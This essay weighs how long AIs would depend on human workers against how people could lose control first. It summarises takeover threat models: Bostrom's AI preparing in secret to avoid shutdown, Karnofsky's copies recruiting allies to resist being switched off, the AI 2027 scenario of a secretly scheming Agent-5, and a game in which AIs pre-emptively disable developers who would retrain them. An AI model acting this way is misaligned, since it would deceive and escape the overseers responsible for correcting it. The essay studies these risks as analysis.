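Cotra's guess for today is also tens of millions, so in Lee's view the number might hardly fall. The two may partly be counting different things. Lee has in mind a modern civilisation with all its products, including some that AIs don't need, such as clothes and hospitals. But AIs that relied on tens of millions of workers would also rely on the people who fed and treated those workers. AIs could also choose simpler methods that companies reject as too slow. For example, electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits and are simpler than the machines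 leading chip plants use, but they are so slow that an AI would need enormous numbers of them.

In an extreme version of this idea, a few robots with solar panels survive after all the people are gone by collecting chips from houses and abandoned data centres. They wouldn't need the grid, and the panels could last for 30 years. Chips are a bigger problem because 2–5% of the hardware in a busy data centre can fail each month, although chips that ran cooler might last much longer. The group could probably keep going for a while, but to keep growing, as Cotra's definition requires, it would eventually have to make new chips.

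Cotra wants to know how many people AIs would need because the number affects how AIs could take over. If they needed only hundreds or thousands, they might manage with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Tens of millions of workers would be much harder to recruit or control.

### What chip workers know

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because they would lack the workers' tacit knowledge, the know-how that manuals do not record. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

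Cotra again answers that companies would train AIs on the experts' work and the AIs could work out the rest. That training requires experts who are present and willing to teach. Companies also need to profit from it, and Lee questioned whether they would profit much. He assumed that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly for when something breaks. If replacing those people didn't make a plant run faster, its owner would save only their salaries. Lee accepted that building more plants would be profitable, and Collier added that efforts to make chips in America keep running short of trained staff.

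How well AIs could work out the rest depends on how soon mistakes show up in a chip plant. If a batch of chips took three months to make and a wrong setting showed up only in the finished product, an AI would get four attempts a year on each production line, however fast it could think. It could try many settings at once, and sensors might detect some faults early. That could considerably shorten the decades Lee expects, but probably not to weeks.

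The thought experiment is also harsher than the future Cotra expects, in which AIs gradually take over the work while the experts are still there. Lee acknowledged that, by then, some AI might already have the information other AIs needed. His argument is strongest for small suppliers that nobody has bothered to automate.

### Delivery robots

Lee's favourite evidence is the slow spread of delivery robots. About six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship Technologies' robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, and suspects some combination of reliability, maintenance work and thin profits.

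Starship has since left George Mason. In June, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would close its American campus business and concentrate on city deliveries, mainly of groceries. It then had about 3,000 robots, 1,200 of them on campuses (The Collegian, *Starship robots blast off to bigger markets*, 2026). A rival, Avride, took over at George Mason in August and planned to serve more than 25 campuses by the end of September (Woolsey, *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University's Fairfax campus*, 2026).

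Starship has grown slowly, to three thousand robots after eight years on campuses. But in Finland, a fleet of about 800 makes roughly one in five grocery deliveries. Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, said in Food On Demand's *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations* that campus work is seasonal and depends on contracts, while groceries sell all year and need different shops and infrastructure. In Fierce Sensors' *Freshman trauma*, he said the robots save up to $4 a delivery compared with a human courier. Starship expects its grocery business to grow tenfold in two years, which would mean doubling about every seven months.

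These are a company's claims about itself, but the Finnish example changes what Lee's story supports. Much the same robot spread slowly in one business and became common in another, so poor hardware can't fully explain the slow adoption. Finding the right customers seems to have mattered at least as much.

Delivery robots also still need help from strangers. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes one lying face down on a Los Angeles pavement, unable to right itself. A passer-by set it back on its wheels, and three hours later he found another pedestrian kicking it. People in several American cities have attacked delivery robots this year. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI."

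### Waymo

Self-driving cars are a better test of Lee's argument about the last 1%. He says that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The technology now basically works, but he expects Waymo to need years before most taxis are driverless.

Sataua (2026) reported in November, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. Even so, on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, because several had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless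 freeway rides nationwide for the second time this year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Later that month the company issued two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the problems still had no fix. The recall documents list eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

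Closed lanes and hand signals are the kind of unusual situation that Lee worries about. Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle these badly. They also rely on remote staff. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" but not autonomous, because these staff help when a car has a problem.

But driving may be an unusually hard test. A robotaxi shares the road with strangers it could kill, so a regulator may stop the whole service after a few errors. The operator of a chip plant can keep strangers out and rearrange the building to suit its robots. Waymo's experience therefore seems a better guide to outdoor work, such as repairing power lines beside a road, than to work inside a factory.

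### More humanoids, but how reliable?

The rapid growth in humanoid robot production is the best recent evidence against Lee. According to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Shipments were therefore doubling about every five months.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other counts for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid, since some companies also sell models on wheels. But even the lowest is above the 16,000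 that Denain and Rivière estimated for all of 2025.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise has begun, although from a very small base. But he also said he would watch their cost and how easily people could repair them, and shipment figures don't measure either. A robot that breaks every week counts the same as one that runs for years or one that a laboratory buys for research. The robots Liao describes were working on trial factory lines, and the ones Meta is testing in its data centres are still slower than its technicians.

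### The speed of institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader argument that change will be slow. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that the last step usually takes decades, as it did when factories switched to electricity, because it is limited by how fast institutions change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because companies have to show that a system is safe on a small scale before they expand its use. They also expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI.

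Starship and Waymo fit this account. Starship needed a different kind of customer, and one state agency's decision led Waymo to suspend freeway rides nationwide.

The best reply from 2026 is Cotra's argument that AIs could become self-sufficient without automating the whole economy. Only the industries that make and run AIs have to automate, and she expects little delay there. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to adopt AI without delaying self-sufficiency. Humanoid robots might also avoid some of the reorganisation that slowed earlier technologies, since they could use the tools and buildings that people use now.

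This reply works better for AI companies and chip plants than for the rest of the supply chain. AIs also need electric utilities, mines and thousands of small manufacturers, which have to get permits and maintain old equipment, often with little money to invest. Rich customers could buy some of these firms or pay them to automate. But if even one essential supplier were delayed, AIs would still need people, though possibly not many.

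### What the next three years could show

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Annual shipments would reach 3.2 million in 2029 if they doubled every six months, or 400,000 if they doubled every year. The higher figure would favour Cotra, particularly if most of the robots did paid work and ran for months between repairs. Lee's forecast would look better if buyers still wanted them mainly for research and shows, or if repairs cost more than the work was worth.

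Cotra would also look for better robotic hands and for general-purpose robots that can cope with changes around them. She says that if such robots don't improve in the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count automation of the AI supply chain by any kind of robot as progress. Better specialised robots without many humanoids would not persuade Lee, because he would expect people to keep doing the last 1% of the work. Staff numbers at chip plants, mines and power stations could help settle this. If output grew while the number of people on site, including repair crews, fell towards zero, that would favour Cotra. If the number levelled off, or rose as companies added machines, that would favour Lee.

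## The case that people could lose control while AIs still need them

People could keep working in chip plants and power stations for decades and still lose control of them. Human rulers have always depended on others. A king can't grow all the food, collect every tax or guard every gate, but he rules as long as enough people do these things when he tells them to. An AI that directed workers, budgets and officials could hold power in the same way.

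Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone partly because it matters for extinction, since an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own power stations would also destroy itself. The milestone is less useful for predicting who will be in control before then. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. Dalrymple expected people to lose control through economic competition, or through AIs that exploit them psychologically. These are guesses, but they leave at least five years between the two events, and AIs would probably still need people for some of that time.

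People can hand a lot of work to AI without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to get it back. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers is still in control if its managers can overrule the AI or replace it. They may no longer be able to do either once nobody at the company knows how to choose suppliers. For this reason, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes control depend on people keeping some abilities of their own.

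### An AI that seeks power

In some scenarios an AI sets out to take control. To succeed, it must be able to do so, and it must either tend to use its abilities against people's wishes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, or be instructed to by somebody.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a takeover in stages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. At first, human programmers make most of the improvements to the AI. Then the AI becomes better at this than they are and quickly makes itself far more intelligent than any person. It plans how to achieve its long-term goals and prepares in secret so that the programmers don't shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly.

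While it prepares in secret, the AI still runs on other people's computers and electricity. Bostrom thinks it could also persuade people to support it, and earn money to buy influence and services. But it doesn't govern anyone for long, because it stays hidden until it hardly needs people. His scenario therefore supports the fairly narrow point that people can have leverage and never use it because they don't know there is anything to stop.

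Bostrom also argues that an AI might hold power more securely than a group of human plotters, because the plotters could turn on each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the other 25, so all 60 have reason to fear the next round. Copies of a single AI with the same aims wouldn't have this problem among themselves, though they would still have it with any human allies, who could change their minds or sell information.

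Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument doesn't require superintelligence. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ computer operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, and they would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and become more numerous still.

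Karnofsky argues that AIs could resist being switched off by recruiting human allies with money, persuasion, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would legally own whatever property the AIs used, so the authorities might see no reason to act. Eventually the AIs might have enough allies and weapons to deter an attack, as some small countries do today.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs work together, though he admits that nobody can be sure they would share enough goals to do so. One reader pointed out that people would have more reason to unite than they do in a civil war, since nearly everyone would lose if the AIs won. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he worries that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning.

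### Governments that build the AI's industry

In *AI 2027*, people lose control about two years before AIs can do without them. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors developed the scenario using about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis. Its most important AIs, Agent-4 and its successor Agent-5, belong to a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario has two endings, and the table follows the one in which the race with China continues.

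| When | What happens | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. | The committee. Two changed votes would have stopped it. |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom in business, lobbying and defence research. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and the US president decides to carry on. | OpenBrain's leaders, the committee and the president |
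| December 2027 | Cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress start to rely on Agent-5's advice. Most users talk to it for hours a day. | Each of them, and anyone with the authority to shut it down |
| First half of 2028 | Officials accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends. OpenBrain releases it to the public, and people begin to lose their jobs. | Officials, who still have to approve major decisions |
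| Rest of 2028 | The American and Chinese AIs each warn their own side about the other's weapons. Both governments create special economic zones, where people build factories under AI direction. | Generals, both governments, investors and the builders |
| 2029 | The two governments agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. | Both governments and the international monitors |
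| Early 2030 | The robot economy needs land that people are using, and the AI gets permission to expand. | Governments, but only formally |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone. | Nobody |

The two endings split at the October vote. In one, people slow down and stay in control. In the other, Agent-5 hardly needs to threaten anyone, because most of those who could refuse have a good reason not to. The president is afraid of falling behind China, and Agent-5 is the best adviser officials have ever had. The builders have lost their old jobs, and the zones offer them very high pay and a share in the profits.

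Kokotajlo's team thinks the scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the early decisions, because the committee and the president already wanted to continue. It is harder to believe for 2028 and 2029, when two rival governments, their armed forces and the press would all have to miss what was happening.

In the scenario, people could probably still "pull the plug" in December 2027, but that was probably also the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI still needs people after that, and they help build the industry that will replace them. The zones, which grow faster because they can trade with the ordinary human economy, are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post by the co-author Scott Alexander, describes a hostile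 AI turning on people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière think plausible even by the end of 2030. Slower robot production would delay self-sufficiency, but it wouldn't necessarily give people back control. If Lee is right about robots and *AI 2027* is right about politics, people could spend decades working for AIs they couldn't overrule. They would also have decades to notice and resist, so the AIs' long dependence would still help people somewhat.

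The scenario's dates are also earlier than the team's median forecasts for human-level AI, which ranged from 2028 to 2035, because Kokotajlo and Lifland say it depicts roughly the most likely single course of events. The order of events matters more here than the dates. Officials need only a screen to consult an AI, so they could come to rely on its advice within months, but the AI would need mines and factories before it could replace workers.

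### Losing control without a plot

People could also lose control without any AI planning it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. Suppose a city judges an AI-run police department by the number of burglaries people report. The department could improve its score by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report, and the second might take less work.

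People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as AI took over more of business and government, Christiano expects the corrections to become too complicated for people to work out. Companies would report higher profits and police forces less crime, while people gradually lost influence over what both did. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and any country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

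Christiano also describes something closer to a takeover. Training might produce some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They would be hard to detect, because being useful and appearing harmless is a good way to gain influence. They wouldn't need a common plan. As armies and government offices became more automated, military leaders might give an order that the systems ignored, then order an emergency response that failed for the same reason.

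*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how institutions could stop serving people even if every AI followed its instructions. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a loyal army has a reason not to mistreat the soldiers' families.

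These reasons would weaken if AI did most of the work. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from workers. A general strike that stopped workers' tax payments for a month would cost the government nearly $7 billion. If automation reduced the workers' share to $10 billion, and AI companies made up the difference, the same strike would cost less than $1 billion. The government could then ignore the strikers. It would also gain less from keeping workers healthy and educated.

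Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. Such governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison doesn't prove that the same would happen with AI. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from something other than taxpayers. However, Norway still needed workers outside the oil industry.

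Giving people a share of the wealth could prevent poverty but make the political problem worse. If citizens lived on payments funded by taxes on AI companies, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Citizens could push for laws to preserve jobs, but companies would have a reason to lobby against these laws and growing profits to fund the lobbying. Governments would also worry that such laws would make them fall behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

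This argument could apply even while AIs still need some people, because they could stop needing most people long before they stop needing everyone. If AIs required 50 million workers, which would fit Lee's guess of tens of millions, that would be 1% of the roughly five billion people of working age. The other 99% could no longer put much pressure on anyone by refusing to work. The essential 1% could still stop the machines, and their employers would have every reason to pay them well.

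### Strikes, defections and cut-offs

The main objection is that people can bring down rulers who depend on them. Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and the shah fled the country within months. His government got little of its money from most Iranians, but it relied on oil revenue, which a small group of workers could stop. Soldiers can also refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

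In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but not how the losses might provoke people to fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at the same speed.

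This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make it much less effective. An automated force would have no soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Jedlička's examples are also mixed, because the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. And Jedlička expects people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI to defend it.

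The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI. The studios still needed them, they knew who their employers were, and they could act together through a union. People trying to stop an AI might have only the first advantage, that the AI still needs them. A technician who replaces a power supply for an AI that is using a false identity doesn't know there is anything to refuse. In *AI 2027*, a few people suspect the AI Agent-5, but their evidence is circumstantial, and others dismiss them because earlier warnings about AI didn't come true. With gradual disempowerment, there may be nobody to expose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

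Knowing the truth wouldn't be enough if people had to act alone. Suppose that 100 firms maintain an AI's data centres, and that it could manage without any 20 of them. A firm that refused to work alone would lose its contract and change nothing. If 30 firms refused together, the AI would start losing machines it couldn't repair. So before taking the risk, each firm would want to know that enough others would join. The AI could offer some of them more money to stay, and it would have a further advantage if the firms used it for advice or to communicate with one another.

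A strike could still succeed. Human rulers also spy on opponents and pay supporters, and some fall anyway. An AI might be better at both, but it might also make more enemies, since it would be asking people to accept a ruler that wasn't human. The outcome would depend a good deal on how many workers the AI needed and how soon they understood what they were working for.

### Which chokepoints would stop working first

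People could lose a chokepoint in two ways. The AI might no longer need what it supplies, or the people with the authority to use it might no longer be free to do so. The second risk is especially high for chokepoints that governments control. Only a government can ban chip exports, for example, so the power to ban them would be no use against an AI that directed the officials in charge, even if the AI still needed new chips every month. The same is true of a court order to freeze a bank account. In *AI 2027*, American officials still have these powers in mid-2028, but they almost always do what Agent-5 recommends.

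An AI in that position could also use the chokepoints itself. For example, it might get a bank that could once have frozen its money to freeze the strike fund of a union that opposed the AI.

Workers would keep their leverage for longer. A technician can stop working without a minister's permission, and refusing would matter until the AI had a robot or another person to do the job. A private cloud company could also close an account without waiting for the government, unless the government ordered it to keep the service running.

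Foreign governments might keep their leverage too. If an AI controlled only one country and needed machines from another, the second country could refuse to sell them. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI removes this obstacle by secretly making a deal with the American one. If the two AIs had remained rivals, or if a third country had made something both needed, people outside the United States and China might still have been able to stop them after December 2027.

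## Whether AIs should be allowed to own and run companies

An AI has no legal standing of its own, so it has to deal with suppliers through a person or a company. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that even an agent using a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries. A court can question those people, and a regulator can fine them.

Some scholars would give up part of this leverage because they think an AI that could legally earn and keep property would have less reason to take it by force. Others argue that legal property rights would make an AI much harder to stop. The dispute became practical this year, when Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for companies run by AI.

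### Why both sides might strike first

The most detailed case for AI rights is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher. The paper considers an AI that has its own goals, can plan around what people will do, and is very roughly as capable as they are. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one might need nothing from them.

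By law, the AI is its developer's property. If it shared 40% of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the developer would want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would help if it resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable the developer first, along with anyone who might help the developer. People can foresee that too, which gives them another reason to delete or retrain the AI quickly.

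Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. In each cell, the first number is what the AIs get and the second is what people get.

| Without contracts | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An attack by people could be as simple as shutting the AIs down. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In an example with invented payoffs, where only the relative sizes matter, the AIs get 1,000 if both sides attack and nothing if only people attack. If people don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists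 call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The figure of 5,000 looks too high for an AI early in the transitional phase, because the AI would have to gain control of people and keep them working. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and that people's larger initial resources might change the result. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest version to solve.

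Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A law against deleting or retraining them might help, but only with the right payoffs. Suppose the law improved the treatment of obedient AIs, so that they got 1,500 for obeying and people got 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight, and people would rather put them to work than leave them alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law would fail, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, which adds up to more than 3,999. People would also be tempted to repeal the law, since the AIs' gains would come out of people's share.

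### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose that the two sides make ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might invent a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case.

To show how a deal creates value, they imagine goods that are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. If the buyer pays 3, the seller has 3 instead of 1, and the buyer is 3 better off. Without a court, the buyer could take the goods and not pay, or the seller could take the money and not deliver, so neither would trade. If each can sue the other for breaking the deal, neither is tempted to cheat.

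One deal is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can keep trading. If each side earns 3 per deal, it will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

| With contracts | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

AIs would also need the right to sue people who harmed them and the right to own property, because otherwise anybody could confiscate their earnings. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs. They think that rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying would make people less safe. They also think property rights would help law enforcement, because a court could use fines to deter an AI that had property to lose.

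Under the payoffs in the second table, peace is possible but not guaranteed. If the AIs expect people to attack, they still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Whether they should trade therefore depends on how likely they think people are to trade. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to the AIs, they should trade when they think that likelihood is above 50%. If it is worth 14,000, anything above 10% is enough. Contracts thus make peace depend on trust, which is an improvement on a game where peace is never the better choice. But a company may find it hard to trust an AI it suspects of lying.

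The result also depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and write that including it would generally just require more deals. But if the discount is large enough, no number of deals would be sufficient, and a risk that trade will end has the same effect. If each deal had a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, each side could expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, and a surprise attack would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein do note that trade must have no fixed end, because if both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it, and then to attack before the other did.

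There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But no group in these studies expected to be able to replace all of the other group's workers with machines.

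### When an AI no longer gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to offer. People own computers and other resources that AIs would want, but can sell each only once. After that, they would have to sell their labour.

For a while, people may be better at some jobs, especially physical ones. Even when AIs are better at everything, people could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they give up less by doing them than AIs would. For example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 of work by doing it herself. AIs might hire people to maintain servers for the same reason, however good their robots were.

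The lawyer runs short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it would instead run short of the chips or electricity needed to run the copies. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by paying people to do work that would otherwise use chips. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do the work more efficiently itself. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

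A shortage of energy seems more likely in the long run, because an AI that could make plenty of chips would need more electricity to run them. Comparative advantage also leaves out the possibility of theft. Suppose a worker does $50,000 worth of work a year, but the land and electricity that support the worker could run machines that do $200,000 worth. An AI that obeyed the law would have to buy the land and electricity, but one strong enough to ignore the law could take them and would gain more than by hiring the worker.

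Rights would therefore be most likely to keep the peace while AIs still needed people, which is also when people have the most leverage without granting rights. Rights might also shorten that period. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to acquire computing power gradually through contracts, and AIs could also spend their earnings on robots and chip plants that made human workers unnecessary. Denying AIs a right to copy or improve themselves might not prevent this, because an AI that could rent servers and hire engineers would have the means to do both. Somebody would have to check how it used those servers and engineers.

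### Companies with nobody to imprison

An AI may not need any new rights, because if it fully controlled a company, it could use the company's existing rights to own property, make contracts and sue. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) includes such a "machine corporation" among the dangers of giving AI almost any rights, and describes a slippery slope that ends with people losing power. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which opposes legal personhood for AI.

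The first concern in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) is that a court can do no worse to a machine corporation than fine or dissolve it. Suppose a company could make $10 million by breaking a rule, with a 20% chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is only $6 million, so breaking the rule pays. A human manager can do the same sum but may also have to consider prison. Fines deter even less if the company owns little, because a company with only $1 million can't lose more than that.

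Software can also copy itself. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits organisations governed through software, and doing business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves the company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. If the regulators could close 50 companies a year and the group could register 50 a day, the regulators would never catch up.

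Intent would also be hard to prove. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, but in a machine corporation the evidence would be in records of the AI's reasoning, which could run to billions of documents. Prosecutors could use another AI to search them, so the volume may not matter much. It would be a bigger problem if nobody could understand the records, and Markovic reports that some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

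At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but a machine corporation could avoid these bans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* quotes an Ohio bill under which no AI system could have "any form of legal personhood". A machine corporation's AI would not need to be a legal person, because the law would treat the corporation as an ordinary company managed by software.

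The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns of a country whose people could be "ruled by non-human corporations". The columnist partly agrees, but adds that ordinary companies already pursue profit regardless of the harm to people. The comparison is fair, though today's companies also have managers who can refuse to break the law, report a crime or go to prison. A machine corporation might employ people, but none of them would be in charge.

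### Keeping a person responsible

Hoel and Aguirre want every company that registers or operates in a country to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. They also propose a national registry of AI agents, with IDs that work like licence plates and link each agent to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Finally, they suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could change those standards so that banks would refuse to serve machine corporations.

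Some people who would allow AI-run companies also want a registry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that secure digital governance can replace human managers, but it still proposes a public registry linking the AIs' actions to known people. American states could add this registry to the company registers they already keep, though the system would eventually need international coordination.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the person responsible. Paid stand-ins could be a serious problem, because a machine corporation that earned $1 million a year could easily pay someone $50,000 to sign the forms, and the same person might sign for hundreds of companies. A limit on the number of companies per person would make stand-ins more expensive. A regulator could also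 test for real control by asking the person to stop a payment or replace the AI. But someone who could do these things might still follow the AI's advice on everything, as the officials in *AI 2027* do.

Real human control would also remove much of what Salib and Goldstein hope to gain. In their proposal, AIs stay peaceful because nobody can easily take away what they earn. A person who could close an AI's company and keep its money would have nearly as much power over the AI as its developer has now. One compromise might be to let an AI keep a limited fund that only a court could seize. But the easier it is for people to take back an AI's property, the less reason the AI has to rely on the law for protection.

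### Delaware, Argentina and California

A draft Delaware law would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. Several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's draft is unusual in specifically allowing AI agents to be managers. Delaware's decision would matter well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). An AI agent already runs a shop in San Francisco as an experiment.

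Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that an AIC could, at the AI's direction, hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. It would have a single member. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, describes the plan as needing only one human, but Stan reports that the member could also be a corporation. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that when one company owns another, the people who control the owner still indirectly control both. This indirect control would be a much weaker protection if one AI-run company could own another.

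The state would begin with a trial under its own supervision. The draft would exempt many of the records that companies gave to regulators from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Companies may have good reasons to keep some of these secret, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the trial was working. Outside scrutiny would be especially useful because Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Delaware secretary of state who would run the scheme, set out the plan with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is building it.

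There is a reasonable argument for a supervised trial. Nay co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that current laws in several states don't clearly stop an AI from running a company. If that is right, the alternative to the AIC may be AI-run companies that nobody supervises. But the AIC wouldn't test Salib and Goldstein's theory, because the AI would manage the company without owning it. An AI with aims of its own would gain control over money and contracts but have no property to lose by misbehaving.

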